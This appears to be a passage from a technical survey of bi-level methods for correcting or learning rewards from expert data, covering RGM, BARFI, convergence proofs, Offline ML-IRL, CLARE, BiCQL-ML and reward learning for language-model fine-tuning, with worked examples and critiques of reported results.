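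The closed form explains what happened on the path. If V is zero, the corrected reward is α f′(d^E/d^D), which is highest for the actions that the expert takes much more often than the random policy. This reward is also the advantage of each action, so it includes the long-term consequences, and an agent can follow it one step at a time. However, V isn't guaranteed to be zero. Any other V would close the gap equally well, and some would give rewards that mislead an agent that looks only one step ahead.

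If a square on the expert's path is wrongly labeled as fire, the cautious policy cannot close the gap with the expert until it enters that square as often as the expert does. The outer problem therefore has to cancel the penalty or make every other route at least as unattractive.

A real fire that the expert avoids is different because its label already agrees with the outer objective. The expert's density ratio there is zero, so the exact solution also requires a low reward. With the chi-squared divergence and α = 1, advantages of −10 and −5 both give zero visits, so the objective is the same for either. With the KL divergence, the objective differs only slightly. Removing the penalty would therefore gain almost nothing, so the correction keeps the label.

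This explanation also implies that RGM cannot use these data to identify a false fire mark on a harmless square off the expert's path. RGM separates real fires from false ones by whether the expert enters the square. The expert's single path would enter neither this square nor a real fire, so RGM would keep the penalty on both.

The sensible directions away from the path are harder to explain. The expert's ratio is zero for every action in those squares, so the exact solution does not rank the actions. The ranking must come from the labels, the random data or the course of training. Comparing the two sets of labels tests only the effect of the fire labels, because both sets have the same path, random trajectories and reward of 10 at the goal. A run with every label set to zero would show how much of the guidance comes from the goal reward.

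The surviving fire labels are useful mainly if something pushes the agent off course. In a deterministic grid, a policy that copies the expert perfectly never comes near a fire that the expert avoided, so it would earn the same return with or without those labels.

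## Training both levels together

If RGM solved its outer problem exactly, the original labels would make no difference. What it learns in practice therefore depends on how much training changes the correction, and on whether following the gradient brings the learned behaviour closer to the expert's.

### The algorithm in order

Li and colleagues first add the expert trajectory to the dataset and train the discriminator, which supplies the density ratio w. The discriminator needs no further training because neither set of data changes afterwards. They then repeat three updates, each time on a mini-batch, a small random sample of recorded transitions:

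1. Adjust V to lower the inner objective under the current corrected reward.
2. Adjust the correction to lower the outer objective, using the current V in place of the exact solution V*.
3. Adjust the policy by weighted cloning, with the current visit ratios as weights.

The third update does not affect the other two, so training the policy only at the end, with V and the correction fixed, would use the same corrected rewards.

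The correction's learning rate is 3 × 10⁻⁷, a thousand times smaller than V's rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. Both networks use Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step. The correction's rate also falls gradually towards zero. Each of its weights can therefore move by only about 0.15 over a million steps.

Li and colleagues limited each correction to between −3 and 3 to keep it comparable in size with the standardised labels. Replacing a label with its negative takes a correction twice the label's size, so this is possible for any label within 1.5 standard deviations of the mean. Rare labels are harder to correct. If one transition in a thousand has a label of 1 and the rest have 0, standardising turns the 1 into about 32, and a correction of −3 lowers it only to about 29.

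In the KL version, exp(advantage/α) is capped at 100, which an advantage of only about 2.3 reaches when α = 0.5. The overall level of V affects which transitions reach the cap, and the inner objective leaves that level undetermined. For example, with γ = 0.99, adding 100 to V in every state lowers every advantage by 1.

Replacing the logarithm of a sum with the mini-batch maximum avoids the extra computation needed to estimate the sum by sampling. The maximum never exceeds the logarithm but can be far below it. For a million pairs with equal advantages, the difference is 13.8.

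RGM normally samples transitions without discounting, but Li and colleagues also tried multiplying each gradient by γᵗ, where t is the step's position in its episode. With half the reward signs flipped, the average score over the twelve D4RL datasets was 45.7 with discounting and 52.0 without. When γ = 0.99, step 500 gets less than 1 per cent of the first step's weight, so discounting leaves much of each episode almost unused.

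### The direct and indirect parts of the gradient

Changing the correction affects the outer objective F in two ways. It changes the reward in the formula for the visit ratio, and it also changes V*, because the inner problem now has a different solution. The hypergradient includes both effects:

dF/dΔr = ∂F/∂Δr + (∂F/∂V*) · (dV*/dΔr).

The first term is the direct part and the second is the indirect part. An update that treats V as a constant includes only the direct part.

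The one-state KL case shows the difference. Let d_i be the share of action i under the cautious policy and d^E_i its share under the expert. Without the normalising factor, d_i is proportional to exp((r̂_i − (1 − γ)V)/α). If V stays fixed, raising r̂_i increases d_i at a rate of d_i/α and leaves the other shares alone. The direct part of the reward gap's gradient is therefore

d_i · (log(d_i/d^E_i) + 1)/α.

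But the shares now add up to more than 1. Solving the inner problem again raises V, which lowers all the shares in proportion. This contributes the indirect part,

−d_i · (KL + 1)/α,

where KL is the current reward gap. Adding the two parts gives the full gradient:

d_i · (log(d_i/d^E_i) − KL)/α.

When the policy equals the expert, the logarithm and the gap are both zero, so the full gradient is zero and training can stop. With V frozen, the gradient there is d_i/α instead. Following it would lower every reward, most of all the reward for the action the expert chooses most often.

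In the two-action example, the expert takes B 90 per cent of the time. Suppose the learner takes small steps along the frozen gradient, solves for V again after each step, and has no limit on the corrections. The policy then settles at taking B 72 per cent of the time, while both rewards keep falling.

The normalising factor can prevent this. If the learner divides the exponentials by their average over the dataset before differentiating, the shares always add up to 1. With only one state, the gradient with V frozen then equals the full gradient. With several states and a separate correction for each pair, the frozen gradient is still zero when the policy's visits match the expert's, but it may differ from the full gradient otherwise.

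The version that Li and colleagues train lacks this factor. Its gradient is not zero at the expert's policy and would raise the rewards of both actions. B's correction soon reaches its limit while A's reward continues to rise, so the policy ends up choosing B 84 per cent of the time, as in the previous section.

Freezing V also leaves out the effect that a reward in one state has on the policy in other states. In the corridor of four cells, a higher reward for moving forward from D should make the robot more likely to move forward from A. That effect passes through the values of the cells in between, so the direct part does not include it. The correction then has to learn from the density ratio in each cell separately.

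Li and colleagues do not say in the paper or their code's README whether the correction's gradient passes through V*. Their pseudocode updates V and the correction with ordinary first-order gradients and has no step that calculates dV*/dΔr. Standard automatic differentiation software treats V's stored weights as constants, so an implementation that follows the pseudocode would omit the indirect part. But this is an inference from the pseudocode, and the released code may differ.

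### Four ways to handle the indirect part

The alternatives are easy to compare on the earlier bi-level example, which has an inner objective of (y − 2x)² and an outer objective of (y − 6)². At x = 1, the inner solution is y = 2, and the true hypergradient is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16.

| Method | Calculation at x = 1 | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Two time scales, with y frozen | Ignores how y depends on x | 0 |
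| Implicit differentiation | Finds dy/dx = 2 from the condition for an inner optimum | −16 |
| Unrolling | Differentiates through three inner steps of size 0.25, starting at y = 0 | −14.9 |
| Penalty | Adds 9 times the inner error to the outer objective | −14.4 |

Training on two time scales means updating the outer variable much more slowly than the inner one. V then stays close to V*, so the learner calculates the direct part at nearly the right point. But the learner still leaves out the indirect part, so in this example x would never move, however small its learning rate.

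Other two-time-scale methods do calculate the indirect part. Li and colleagues cite one by Hong and colleagues as a precedent, but Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, list it among the methods that use the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) uses three time scales to tune a simulator. The value function and its sensitivities to the other variables change fastest, the policy more slowly, and the simulator slowest. The paper proves that this scheme converges with probability 1, but the scheme estimates the sensitivities explicitly.

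Implicit differentiation starts from the fact that the inner gradient is zero at the optimum. If x changes, y must change so that the gradient stays zero. For an inner objective G, this gives

dy/dx = −(∂²G/∂y²)⁻¹ · ∂²G/∂x∂y = −(2)⁻¹ × (−4) = 2.

With a neural network, the first factor is the inverse of a Hessian. RGM's V network for the walker has about 71,000 weights, so its Hessian has about five billion entries. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* that estimating such terms in online reinforcement learning also takes many samples.

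Unrolling avoids inverting the Hessian by differentiating through the inner training steps. The learner has to store these, so memory use grows with the number of steps, and stopping early leaves an error.

Penalty methods use only first derivatives. They minimise the outer objective plus λ times the amount by which y falls short of solving the inner problem. In the example, this means choosing y to minimise

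(y − 6)² + λ(y − 2x)².

With x = 1 and λ = 9, the best y is 2.4. Differentiating the penalty with respect to x gives −4 × 9 × (2.4 − 2) = −14.4, and a larger λ moves this closer to −16. In reinforcement learning, measuring the shortfall usually requires a second policy trained on the inner objective alone. The maximum-likelihood methods in the next section avoid much of this work because their outer objective has a simpler gradient.

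### BARFI

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, use implicit differentiation to correct a reward online. Their method, BARFI, starts with two rewards. The primary reward r_p expresses the goal, and the method trusts it. The auxiliary reward r_aux is a designer's heuristic, meant to speed up learning but possibly wrong. In most of their experiments, the policy trains on the blend

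r_φ(s, a) = φ₁(s) + φ₂(s) · r_p(s, a) + φ₃(s) · r_aux(s, a).

Setting φ₃ to zero removes the heuristic, and because φ₃ depends on the state, BARFI can also remove it only where it misleads. The inner problem trains a policy on r_φ with a discount factor γ_φ that BARFI also learns. The outer problem chooses the blend and the discount factor to maximise

J(policy trained on r_φ and γ_φ) − λ · γ_φ,

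where J is the expected return under the primary reward. BARFI therefore judges the trained policy by a trusted reward, whereas RGM judges it by expert data.

The second term in the outer objective favors a small discount factor. A policy trained with a small discount factor can do well only if the reward quickly shows which actions are good. Without this term, ignoring a helpful heuristic could score as well as using it.

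Let θ be the policy's parameters and Δ(θ, φ) the inner update, which is zero once the policy has converged. The hypergradient is then

dJ/dφ = −(∂J/∂θ) · H⁻¹ · A, with H = ∂Δ/∂θ and A = ∂Δ/∂φ.

A gives the effect of a change in the reward on the inner update, H⁻¹ converts this effect into a shift in the policy, and ∂J/∂θ gives the resulting change in the primary return. To avoid storing H, Gupta and colleagues approximate its inverse with a Neumann series. For a single positive number h, the series is

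1/h = η · [1 + (1 − ηh) + (1 − ηh)² + …],

provided ηh is less than 2. The version for matrices needs only products of H with a vector, so its cost grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

With few terms, the approximation understates the policy's response in directions where the inner objective has low curvature. On three of their four tasks, Gupta and colleagues list η = 0.0005 and a setting that gives six terms. With these values, the series recovers 98 per cent of 1/h if the curvature h is 1,000, but only 0.3 per cent if h is 1.

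A small change in the reward also often leaves the best policy unchanged, so the hypergradient is zero and doesn't show how to change the reward. Gupta and colleagues suggest penalising large policy weights or adding an entropy bonus, so that the policy varies smoothly with the reward. RGM's KL penalty has a similar effect. In the two-action example, even a small change in the difference between A's and B's rewards shifts the policy.

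BARFI begins with a warm-up on the plain sum of the two rewards. For CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, this lasts 150 episodes. It then repeats a cycle:

1. Collect three new episodes with the current policy.
2. Use them to update the blend and the discount factor.
3. Add them to the stored data and make 15 policy updates, starting from the previous policy.

The hypergradient formula assumes the policy has converged, but it may not converge in 15 updates. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the error is bounded if the policy ends up close to the optimum.

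The experiments compared BARFI with adding the two rewards and with an extension of potential-based shaping. CartPole's maximum return is 500. In MountainCar, a car must build up speed to climb a hill, and reaching the top earns a reward of 1.

| Task and heuristic | BARFI | Plain sum | Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, rewards a good controller's actions | 487.2 | 498.9 | 9.0 |
| CartPole, rewards a bad controller's actions | 475.5 | 9.0 | 500.0 |
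| MountainCar, rewards pushing in the direction of motion | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| MountainCar, rewards speed | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

BARFI loses little performance when the heuristic is good and prevents a collapse on CartPole when it is bad. The shaping results provide little evidence about ordinary shaping, because these heuristics mostly depend on the action, whereas the guarantee that Ng and colleagues proved requires a potential that depends only on the state.

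In a grid world, reaching the goal earned 100 and a misleading heuristic gave 50 for each visit to the centre, which rewards the same circling as the bicycle's bonus. BARFI learned to turn the 50 into a penalty. Another heuristic was wrong only near the start, and BARFI cancelled it there but could still use it near the goal.

The largest test used a halfcheetah with a neural-network policy. When Gupta and colleagues quadrupled the usual torque penalty, BARFI and an unrolled version of it made progress, while the baselines did not. But the policy network had only one hidden layer of 32 units, and the learned reward had only two adjustable numbers, a constant and the weight of the penalty. RGM's correction is a neural network, so this is weak evidence that implicit differentiation would work at RGM's scale. BARFI also needs new episodes for every outer update, which an offline learner cannot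 collect.

### What the convergence proofs cover

Convergence proofs for these methods usually show that the outer gradient becomes small. Zeng and colleagues compare methods by the number of samples needed to reduce the squared gradient to a tolerance ε. A small gradient indicates a stationary point, which may not be the best reward.

*On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gave the first sample complexity bound for bi-level reinforcement learning. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed to reach a tolerance ε grows like ε⁻³, so halving the tolerance takes about eight times as many samples. The result covers continuous states and actions, but it relies on a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared gradient to be at least proportional to the gap between the current and best objective values.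 The objective can therefore be flat only at its best value. Saxena and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, explain that the proof imposes this condition on the outer objective. That is a strong assumption when the outer variable is a neural-network reward.

Saxena and colleagues remove the condition and improve the rate to ε⁻². Their inner problem includes an entropy bonus of strength τ, for which the ideal policy chooses actions in proportion to exp(Q(s, a)/τ). When the reward changes, the logarithm of an action's probability changes by

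(change in Q(s, a) − average change in Q in state s)/τ.

The change in Q is a discounted sum of the changes in later rewards. A learner can therefore estimate it without a Hessian, by ordinary value learning with the gradient of the reward in place of the reward. The full gradient in the one-state example has the same form, since each action's effect appears relative to an average. RGM penalises visits as well as action probabilities, so the formula does not apply directly to problems with several states.

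Zeng and colleagues update both levels in a single loop with a penalty method. With a fixed entropy bonus, their bound on the number of samples grows as ε⁻³, where ε is the tolerance. If the bonus gradually shrinks to zero, so that the method solves the original problem, the bound grows as ε⁻¹⁰, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by about a thousand. Their proof requires finitely many states and actions, a policy stored as a table, a starting distribution that includes every state, and a Markov chain that is ergodic under every policy.

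An inner problem may also have several best policies, and a tiny change in the reward can switch between them. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) deals with this by judging the reward on the policy that a fixed training algorithm returns. The method adds randomness to the training rewards without changing their averages. The outer variable then affects training only through known probabilities, which gives an unbiased gradient without differentiating through the inner updates. The number of samples grows like ε⁻² in the outer tolerance ε and δ⁻⁶ in the inner accuracy δ, so an accurate inner solution requires many samples.

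Constraints in the inner problem cause a further difficulty. Many proofs require certain conditions to hold at every value of the outer variable. *On the Nature of Regularity Assumptions in Bilevel Optimization* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2026) constructs problems in which no sufficiently small perturbation can make these conditions hold everywhere. Near a point where they fail, the formulas for the hypergradient become ill-conditioned, so small errors can change the result greatly.

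The chi-squared version of RGM has a constraint of this kind, because visits cannot be negative. When an advantage falls to −α, the visit ratio reaches zero and its slope drops from 1/α to 0, which creates a corner. The KL version has none because its ratio is always positive, although in practice the cap on the exponential introduces a corner.

The result by Zeng and colleagues does not cover neural-network policies. Those by Gaur and colleagues, Saxena and colleagues, and Saxena and Aggarwal allow general parameterised policies, including neural networks that satisfy the proofs' other conditions. In the bound by Saxena and colleagues, if the network cannot represent the ideal policy, the gradient has an error that more samples do not remove. None of these proofs covers RGM as its pseudocode describes it, with a fixed dataset, a neural network for V and an outer update that treats V as a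 constant.

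## Learning the whole reward by maximum likelihood

RGM keeps the given reward labels and learns a term to add to each, even though its exact solution would cancel the labels. A second family of bi-level methods ignores the labels and, in the outer problem, learns a complete reward function that makes the expert's recorded actions as likely as possible.

The main offline version is Offline ML-IRL, which dates from 2023. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes it in full. The penalty method in the previous section is by a different Zeng and colleagues. Offline ML-IRL takes a large set of transitions (s, a, s′) without rewards and a small set of expert trajectories.

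### A policy trained inside a world model

The learner first trains a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. For the simulated robots, this is an ensemble of neural networks, each of which outputs a Gaussian distribution over next states. A penalty U(s, a) lowers the reward where the predictions are uncertain. One version of U is the negative of the largest spread that any network in the ensemble predicts.

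The inner problem takes a reward r and finds the policy that maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + U(sₜ, aₜ) + H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

over trajectories in the world model. H is the entropy of the policy's choice of action. With this bonus, the best policy is

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a).

The outer problem chooses r to maximise the log-likelihood of the expert's actions,

L = E[ Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ] over expert trajectories.

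Behaviour cloning maximises the same quantity, apart from the discounting, but searches over policies directly. With an entropy bonus, almost any policy is optimal for some reward, so an exact solution with an unrestricted reward would copy the expert's action frequencies, as cloning does. Any advantage over cloning must come from how training affects the policy in states the expert never visited.

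### A gradient without a Hessian

The previous section described the trouble of calculating how the inner solution shifts when the reward changes. Here most of that trouble disappears. Since log π = Q − V, and Q is r + U plus the discounted value of the next state, the values along an expert trajectory cancel in the same way as shaping terms do. What remains is

L̂ = (the expert's discounted total of r + U) − V(s₀).

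V(s₀) is the best score attainable in the inner problem. A small change in the reward also shifts the best policy, but that shift has no first-order effect on V(s₀), because the policy was already at its maximum. The gradient is therefore

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ, aₜ) ] over expert trajectories − the same average over the policy's trajectories in the world model.

Each update raises the reward for what the expert does and lowers it for what the current policy does. In the two-action example, the expert takes B 90 per cent of the time, and a policy trained on a reward of zero takes it half the time. The gradient therefore raises B's reward in proportion to 0.9 − 0.5 and lowers A's equally, and it reaches zero when B's reward exceeds A's by log 9, or 2.20. The difference was larger in RGM, at 3.58, because RGM keeps the policy close to the data, whereas entropy only favours an even mix.

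If each state-action pair has its own reward, the gradient is zero only when the policy's visits in the world model equal the expert's. RGM aims for the same match. The penalty U plays the same role here as the labels do in RGM, because L̂ depends on r and U only through their sum, so a sufficiently flexible reward can cancel U completely. In practice, U affects which policies the learner tries during training and which reward a smooth network learns.

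The method can improve on cloning by learning from the policy's trajectories in the world model. For example, if an expert walker never stumbled, its data doesn't show what to do in a stumble. But if the policy stumbles in the world model, the updates lower the reward for the states it reaches, and later policies learn to avoid them.

Zeng and colleagues alternate between 20 episodes of policy training in the world model and one reward update, because finding the best policy for every candidate reward would take too long. Each reward update compares an expert trajectory with one from the current policy. They prove that the average squared gradient shrinks like 1/√K over K updates, apart from an error due to imperfect value estimates.

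### Where the data have to reach

The values cancel exactly only if the world model predicts the right next states for the pairs the expert visits. Mistakes elsewhere do not enter this calculation. Zeng and colleagues accordingly prove that

|L − L̂| ≤ γC/(1 − γ) · (average error of the world model under d^E),

where the error at a pair is the sum of the absolute errors in the predicted probabilities, and C is an upper limit on the size of V. The transition dataset therefore has to cover the expert's state-action pairs and nothing more. With finitely many states, the number of transitions that guarantees an accuracy of ε grows with the number of pairs the expert visits, times the number of states it visits, divided by ε².

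The bound is loose, partly because C itself contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, four actions, and rewards and penalties of at most 1 in size, a model error of only 0.001 allows L and L̂ to differ by about 34. For comparison, choosing among the four actions at random gives an L of about −139.

The guarantee for Offline ML-IRL concerns L, the likelihood of the expert's actions in the expert's states. Cloning maximises that likelihood without a world model, so the theorem is no reason to expect higher returns than cloning. The reason to prefer Offline ML-IRL is its behaviour in states the expert didn't visit, but the theorem doesn't require the world model to be accurate there.

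### Why a linear reward has no false summits

A reward is linear if it is a weighted sum of fixed features, as the walker's true reward is. For linear rewards, Zeng and colleagues prove that any point where the gradient of L̂ is zero is a global maximum. At such a point, the policy's discounted total of each feature in the world model equals the expert's.

They remark that the problem is not concave and use a saddle-point argument, but a shorter argument shows that L̂ is concave. For any fixed policy, the score in the inner problem is a straight-line function of the weights. V(s₀) is the maximum of these scores over all policies, so it is convex. L̂ is a linear function minus this convex one, so it is concave and has no local maxima below the global one. This argument does not apply to the robot experiments, which use a neural-network reward, because the scores are then no longer straight-line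 functions of the weights.

### Results with one, five and ten trajectories

The main experiments use "5,000 expert demonstrations", where each demonstration is a single transition. A trajectory contains 1,000 transitions, so the learner receives five trajectories. The table gives average returns over six random seeds. ValueDICE is an imitation method that matches the expert's state-action visits without a world model. In this comparison, ValueDICE and cloning train only on the expert data, so their results are the same for all three transition datasets.

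| Robot and dataset | Offline ML-IRL | CLARE | Cloning | ValueDICE | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper medium | 2,453 | 3,015 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,512 |
| hopper medium-replay | 3,046 | 2,888 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,512 |
| hopper medium-expert | 3,347 | 3,350 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,512 |
| halfcheetah medium | 7,641 | 841 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 12,175 |
| halfcheetah medium-replay | 9,237 | 437 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 12,175 |
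| halfcheetah medium-expert | 11,231 | 623 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 12,175 |
| walker medium | 3,989 | 237 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 5,384 |
| walker medium-replay | 3,995 | 292 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 5,384 |
| walker medium-expert | 4,201 | 960 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 5,384 |

Offline ML-IRL ranks first on every halfcheetah and walker dataset, and on halfcheetah with medium-expert transitions it reaches 92 per cent of the expert's return. On hopper medium it ranks last, with a return 348 below that of cloning. The standard deviation there is 717, so this difference could be due to chance.

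The transition data affect the score more than the number of demonstrations does. On halfcheetah medium, Offline ML-IRL scored 7,690 with one trajectory, 7,641 with five and 7,706 with ten. Switching to medium-expert transitions raised the score by more than 3,000. This fits the coverage result, because the medium data contain no expert running and Zeng and colleagues don't add the expert trajectories to the world model's training data. Medium-replay transitions also give a higher score than medium ones on halfcheetah, although the dataset is much smaller. A world model evidently benefits from varied behaviour. In the wrong-label experiments, the same variety made medium-replay the hard dataset.

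Cloning gains more from extra demonstrations. On the hopper, its score rises from 844 with one trajectory to 3,237 with ten, which beats Offline ML-IRL on two of the three hopper datasets. ValueDICE scores 3,443 with ten trajectories and beats Offline ML-IRL on all three.

These comparisons favour Offline ML-IRL in that neither cloning nor ValueDICE receives the expert half of the medium-expert transitions. A discriminator-based method such as SMODICE would have been a fairer baseline because it uses both the demonstrations and the transitions. The tables also contain suspicious repetitions. Cloning on the halfcheetah has a standard deviation of exactly 2,835.55 with both five and ten trajectories, and CLARE's medium and medium-replay results for that robot are identical in the two tables.

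Zeng and colleagues also tested the learned reward separately from the policy. They learned a reward with the medium-expert data, used it to label the medium-replay transitions, and trained an ordinary offline algorithm on the labeled data. The resulting policy performed about as well as one trained by running Offline ML-IRL directly on medium-replay. They did not report a control with all rewards set to zero.

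### CLARE and its low scores

*CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) makes the learned reward conservative. It also trains a policy with an entropy bonus in a world model and updates the reward by raising the expert's rewards and lowering those of the policy's trajectories. A third term raises the reward of every recorded state-action pair by a weight β(s, a), which favors pairs found in the data over those that only the world model has produced.

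The extra term changes the target. Yue and colleagues prove that the policy tries to match a blend of visits,

(d^E + β · d^D) / Z,

where d^D covers the expert and other data together and Z makes the total 1. If β is zero, the target is the expert. If β is 1 everywhere, half of the target comes from the combined data. To choose β, they derive an upper bound on how far the policy's return falls short of the expert's. It adds the world model's error along the policy's path to the distance from the expert's visits, and they set the weights to minimise this sum.

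Zeng and colleagues argue that CLARE scores low because it matches all the data, which means imitating a poor policy when expert data are scarce and most transitions come from that policy. This can be only part of the reason. The mediocre halfcheetah runner in D4RL earns a return of nearly 5,000, so a policy that imitated it would score far above CLARE's 841. CLARE scores even lower, 623, on medium-expert, where half the transitions come from an expert. Zeng and colleagues also mention that matching visits in an inaccurate world model can fail. That explanation fits these scores better, though their own method does the same kind of matching. Yue and colleagues report large gains for CLARE over earlier methods with small datasets, so differences in settings or implementation may account for some of the gap.

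### BiCQL-ML

The more recent *BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025) uses neither a world model nor a policy network. Its inner problem is conservative Q-learning, and its policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a). The outer objective is again the likelihood of the expert's actions.

Park's algorithm holds Q fixed while updating the reward. As Park acknowledges, the gradient of the likelihood with respect to the reward is then exactly zero, as it was with y frozen in the earlier bi-level example. Park replaces the likelihood with a regression that moves r(s, a) towards

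Q(s, a) − γV(s′), with V(s′) = log Σ exp Q(s′, a′).

This target undoes the value update. If Q solved that update exactly, Q would equal r + γV(s′), the target would equal the old reward, and nothing would change. Only the conservative penalty prevents this. Suppose rewards and values are exact tables and transitions are deterministic, and write μ(a|s) for the share of action a among the recorded actions in state s. Setting the derivative of Park's inner loss to zero gives

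Q(s, a) − γV(s′) = r(s, a) + α(1 − π(a|s)/μ(a|s)),

where α is the strength of the penalty. Each round therefore raises the reward of actions that the policy takes less often than the dataset does, and lowers the reward of those it takes more often. The process comes to rest when the policy copies the dataset.

The expert does not appear in this formula. In the two-action example with α = 1 and rewards that start at zero, the first round gives A a reward of 0.15 and B a reward of −0.60. Later rounds converge to a policy that takes B 20 per cent of the time, like the dataset, although the expert takes it 90 per cent of the time. Park's equation averages the regression over all offline data, while the pseudocode samples only expert transitions. Sampling only expert transitions affects which rewards are updated, but it does not change the regression target or, in this example, the policy the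 method converges to. The method would recover the expert's behaviour if the dataset contained only expert data, but cloning would also do so in that case.

Park's convergence proof assumes that one full round brings any two rewards closer together. This cannot hold for a reward network that can add a constant to its output. If two rewards differ by 1 everywhere and γ = 0.99, their Q values differ by 100. The regression targets then differ by 100 − 99 = 1, so the rewards are as far apart as before. Two rewards that differ by potential-based shaping also keep the same difference after each round. The proof also defines the outer step as maximising the likelihood with Q fixed, but the likelihood is then the same for every reward.

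The experiments use the halfcheetah, hopper, walker and a four-legged "ant", with one or ten expert trajectories. In Park's learning curves, BiCQL-ML with one trajectory beats cloning, ValueDICE and an online imitation method on every robot except the halfcheetah, where ValueDICE is slightly better. With ten, BiCQL-ML matches or beats all three methods. Park does not compare it with offline ML-IRL. To obtain a policy, Park trains soft actor-critic on the finished reward and counts environment steps, so the policy apparently learns by interacting with the simulator, which cloning never does. Only the reward learning is offline, so the results give little evidence of how well the reward would work for an offline learner.

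### Language models and their own answers

The same mathematics applies to language models, with human-written answers as the expert data. The state is the prompt plus the answer so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the next state is the current state with that token added. The transitions are known exactly, so there are no errors from a learned world model. A language model can also generate new answers without the risks of trying out a new policy on a patient or a robot. Many methods for language models generate answers throughout training. This requires no new human data, but it means that, unlike offline robot methods, they do not learn only from a fixed dataset.

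The usual way to train on human answers is supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning for text. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, replace it with a bi-level problem. The inner policy maximises a reward minus β times its KL divergence from a reference model, and the outer problem maximises the likelihood of the human answers. They illustrate the benefit with one prompt, three possible answers, and a dataset that contains only the third. Fine-tuning gives the third answer a probability of 1. If rewards must lie between 0 and R, the bi-level solution gives it

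e^(R/β) / (2 + e^(R/β)),

which is 79 per cent for R/β = 2. The limit on the reward is what preserves the other answers, much as RGM's limit on its correction preserves the labels. With R/β = 10, the probability is 99.99 per cent.

One of their two algorithms, RFT, trains a separate reward model to score human answers above the language model's own. In the experiments it does this once, for the whole dataset, and then trains the policy once, so the levels do not alternate. The other algorithm, IRFT, has no separate reward model. The inner solution makes the reward equal to β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt, where π_ref is the reference model, so the language model can supply its own reward. The gradient of the likelihood becomes

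E[∇ log π(y|x)] over human answers y − E[∇ log π(ỹ|x)] over the model's answers ỹ.

With freshly generated answers, the second average is zero because the probabilities of all answers always add up to 1, so the expected gradient is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. IRFT differs from fine-tuning in practice because it reuses generated answers for many updates and passes the difference between the two log-ratios through a nonlinear loss function.

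The gains are small. On six benchmarks, a model with 1.4 billion parameters averaged 37.27 both before and after further fine-tuning, and 37.69 with the best IRFT setting. An already fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters rose from 59.48 to 61.03 with the best IRFT setting, but reached 61.02 with two rounds of SPIN, an earlier self-play method that amounts to IRFT with few rounds of generation. The other four IRFT settings scored between 59.85 and 60.71, so scores differed far more between settings than between the best setting and SPIN. RFT's results are more encouraging. After training on preferred answers alone, RFT and IRFT both gave the preferred answers in a held-out set of pairs more probability than the rejected ones, while fine-tuning did the reverse.

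### Adding preferences to demonstrations

Human feedback often takes the form of comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) normally fine-tunes on demonstrations first, then learns a reward from the comparisons, then trains the policy on that reward. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, learn one reward from both kinds of data. Their method, AIHF, maximises

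w · (log-likelihood of the demonstrations) + (log-likelihood of the comparisons),

where the first term depends on the policy that is best for the reward, and the second on the reward itself. If w is zero, the reward no longer depends on the policy, and the last two stages of RLHF return.

For example, suppose 90 of 100 demonstrations give answer B rather than A, and B wins 6 of 10 comparisons. RLHF in effect adds the two reward estimates, which multiplies the odds for B from the demonstrations (9 to 1) by those from the comparisons (1.5 to 1). Its policy therefore chooses B 93 per cent of the time, a higher share than in either dataset. AIHF pools the counts, giving B 96 out of 110, so its policy chooses B 87 per cent of the time. The noisy comparisons have little effect on this result because there are only ten of them.

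Li, Zeng and colleagues tested AIHF on language models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters with 10,000 demonstrations, and on a 7-billion-parameter model with 208,000 demonstrations and 61,100 comparisons. AIHF outscored RLHF in both settings, and on the smaller models it also stayed closer to the starting model. They then trained policies for the hopper, halfcheetah and walker on 10,000 demonstrations and 20,000 preferences. The demonstrations were better than the preferred behaviour. On the halfcheetah, for example, the demonstrations had an average return of 11,635, against 9,434 for the preferred behaviour. AIHF started from a random policy and still overtook RLHF, which started from a cloned one. AIHF learned online in these tasks, using soft actor-critic, so the result does not carry over directly to a fixed dataset.

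A variant called Direct AIHF is fully offline. It trains the language model on recorded demonstrations and comparisons with an ordinary supervised loss. It gives up the bi-level structure, because it no longer requires the policy to be optimal for an explicit reward. It also beat the RLHF model at 7 billion parameters. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, an October 2026 review, presents AIHF as a bridge between supervised and reinforcement-based training.

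### Rewards for any prediction problem

*From Data to Rewards* (Benechehab, Singer and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to any model that predicts an output y from an input x. The inner problem trains the model by policy gradient to produce outputs with high reward, with an entropy bonus of strength λ. The outer problem chooses the reward that makes the recorded outputs most likely. The method is also offline, because it rewards the model's samples by comparing them with recorded outputs.

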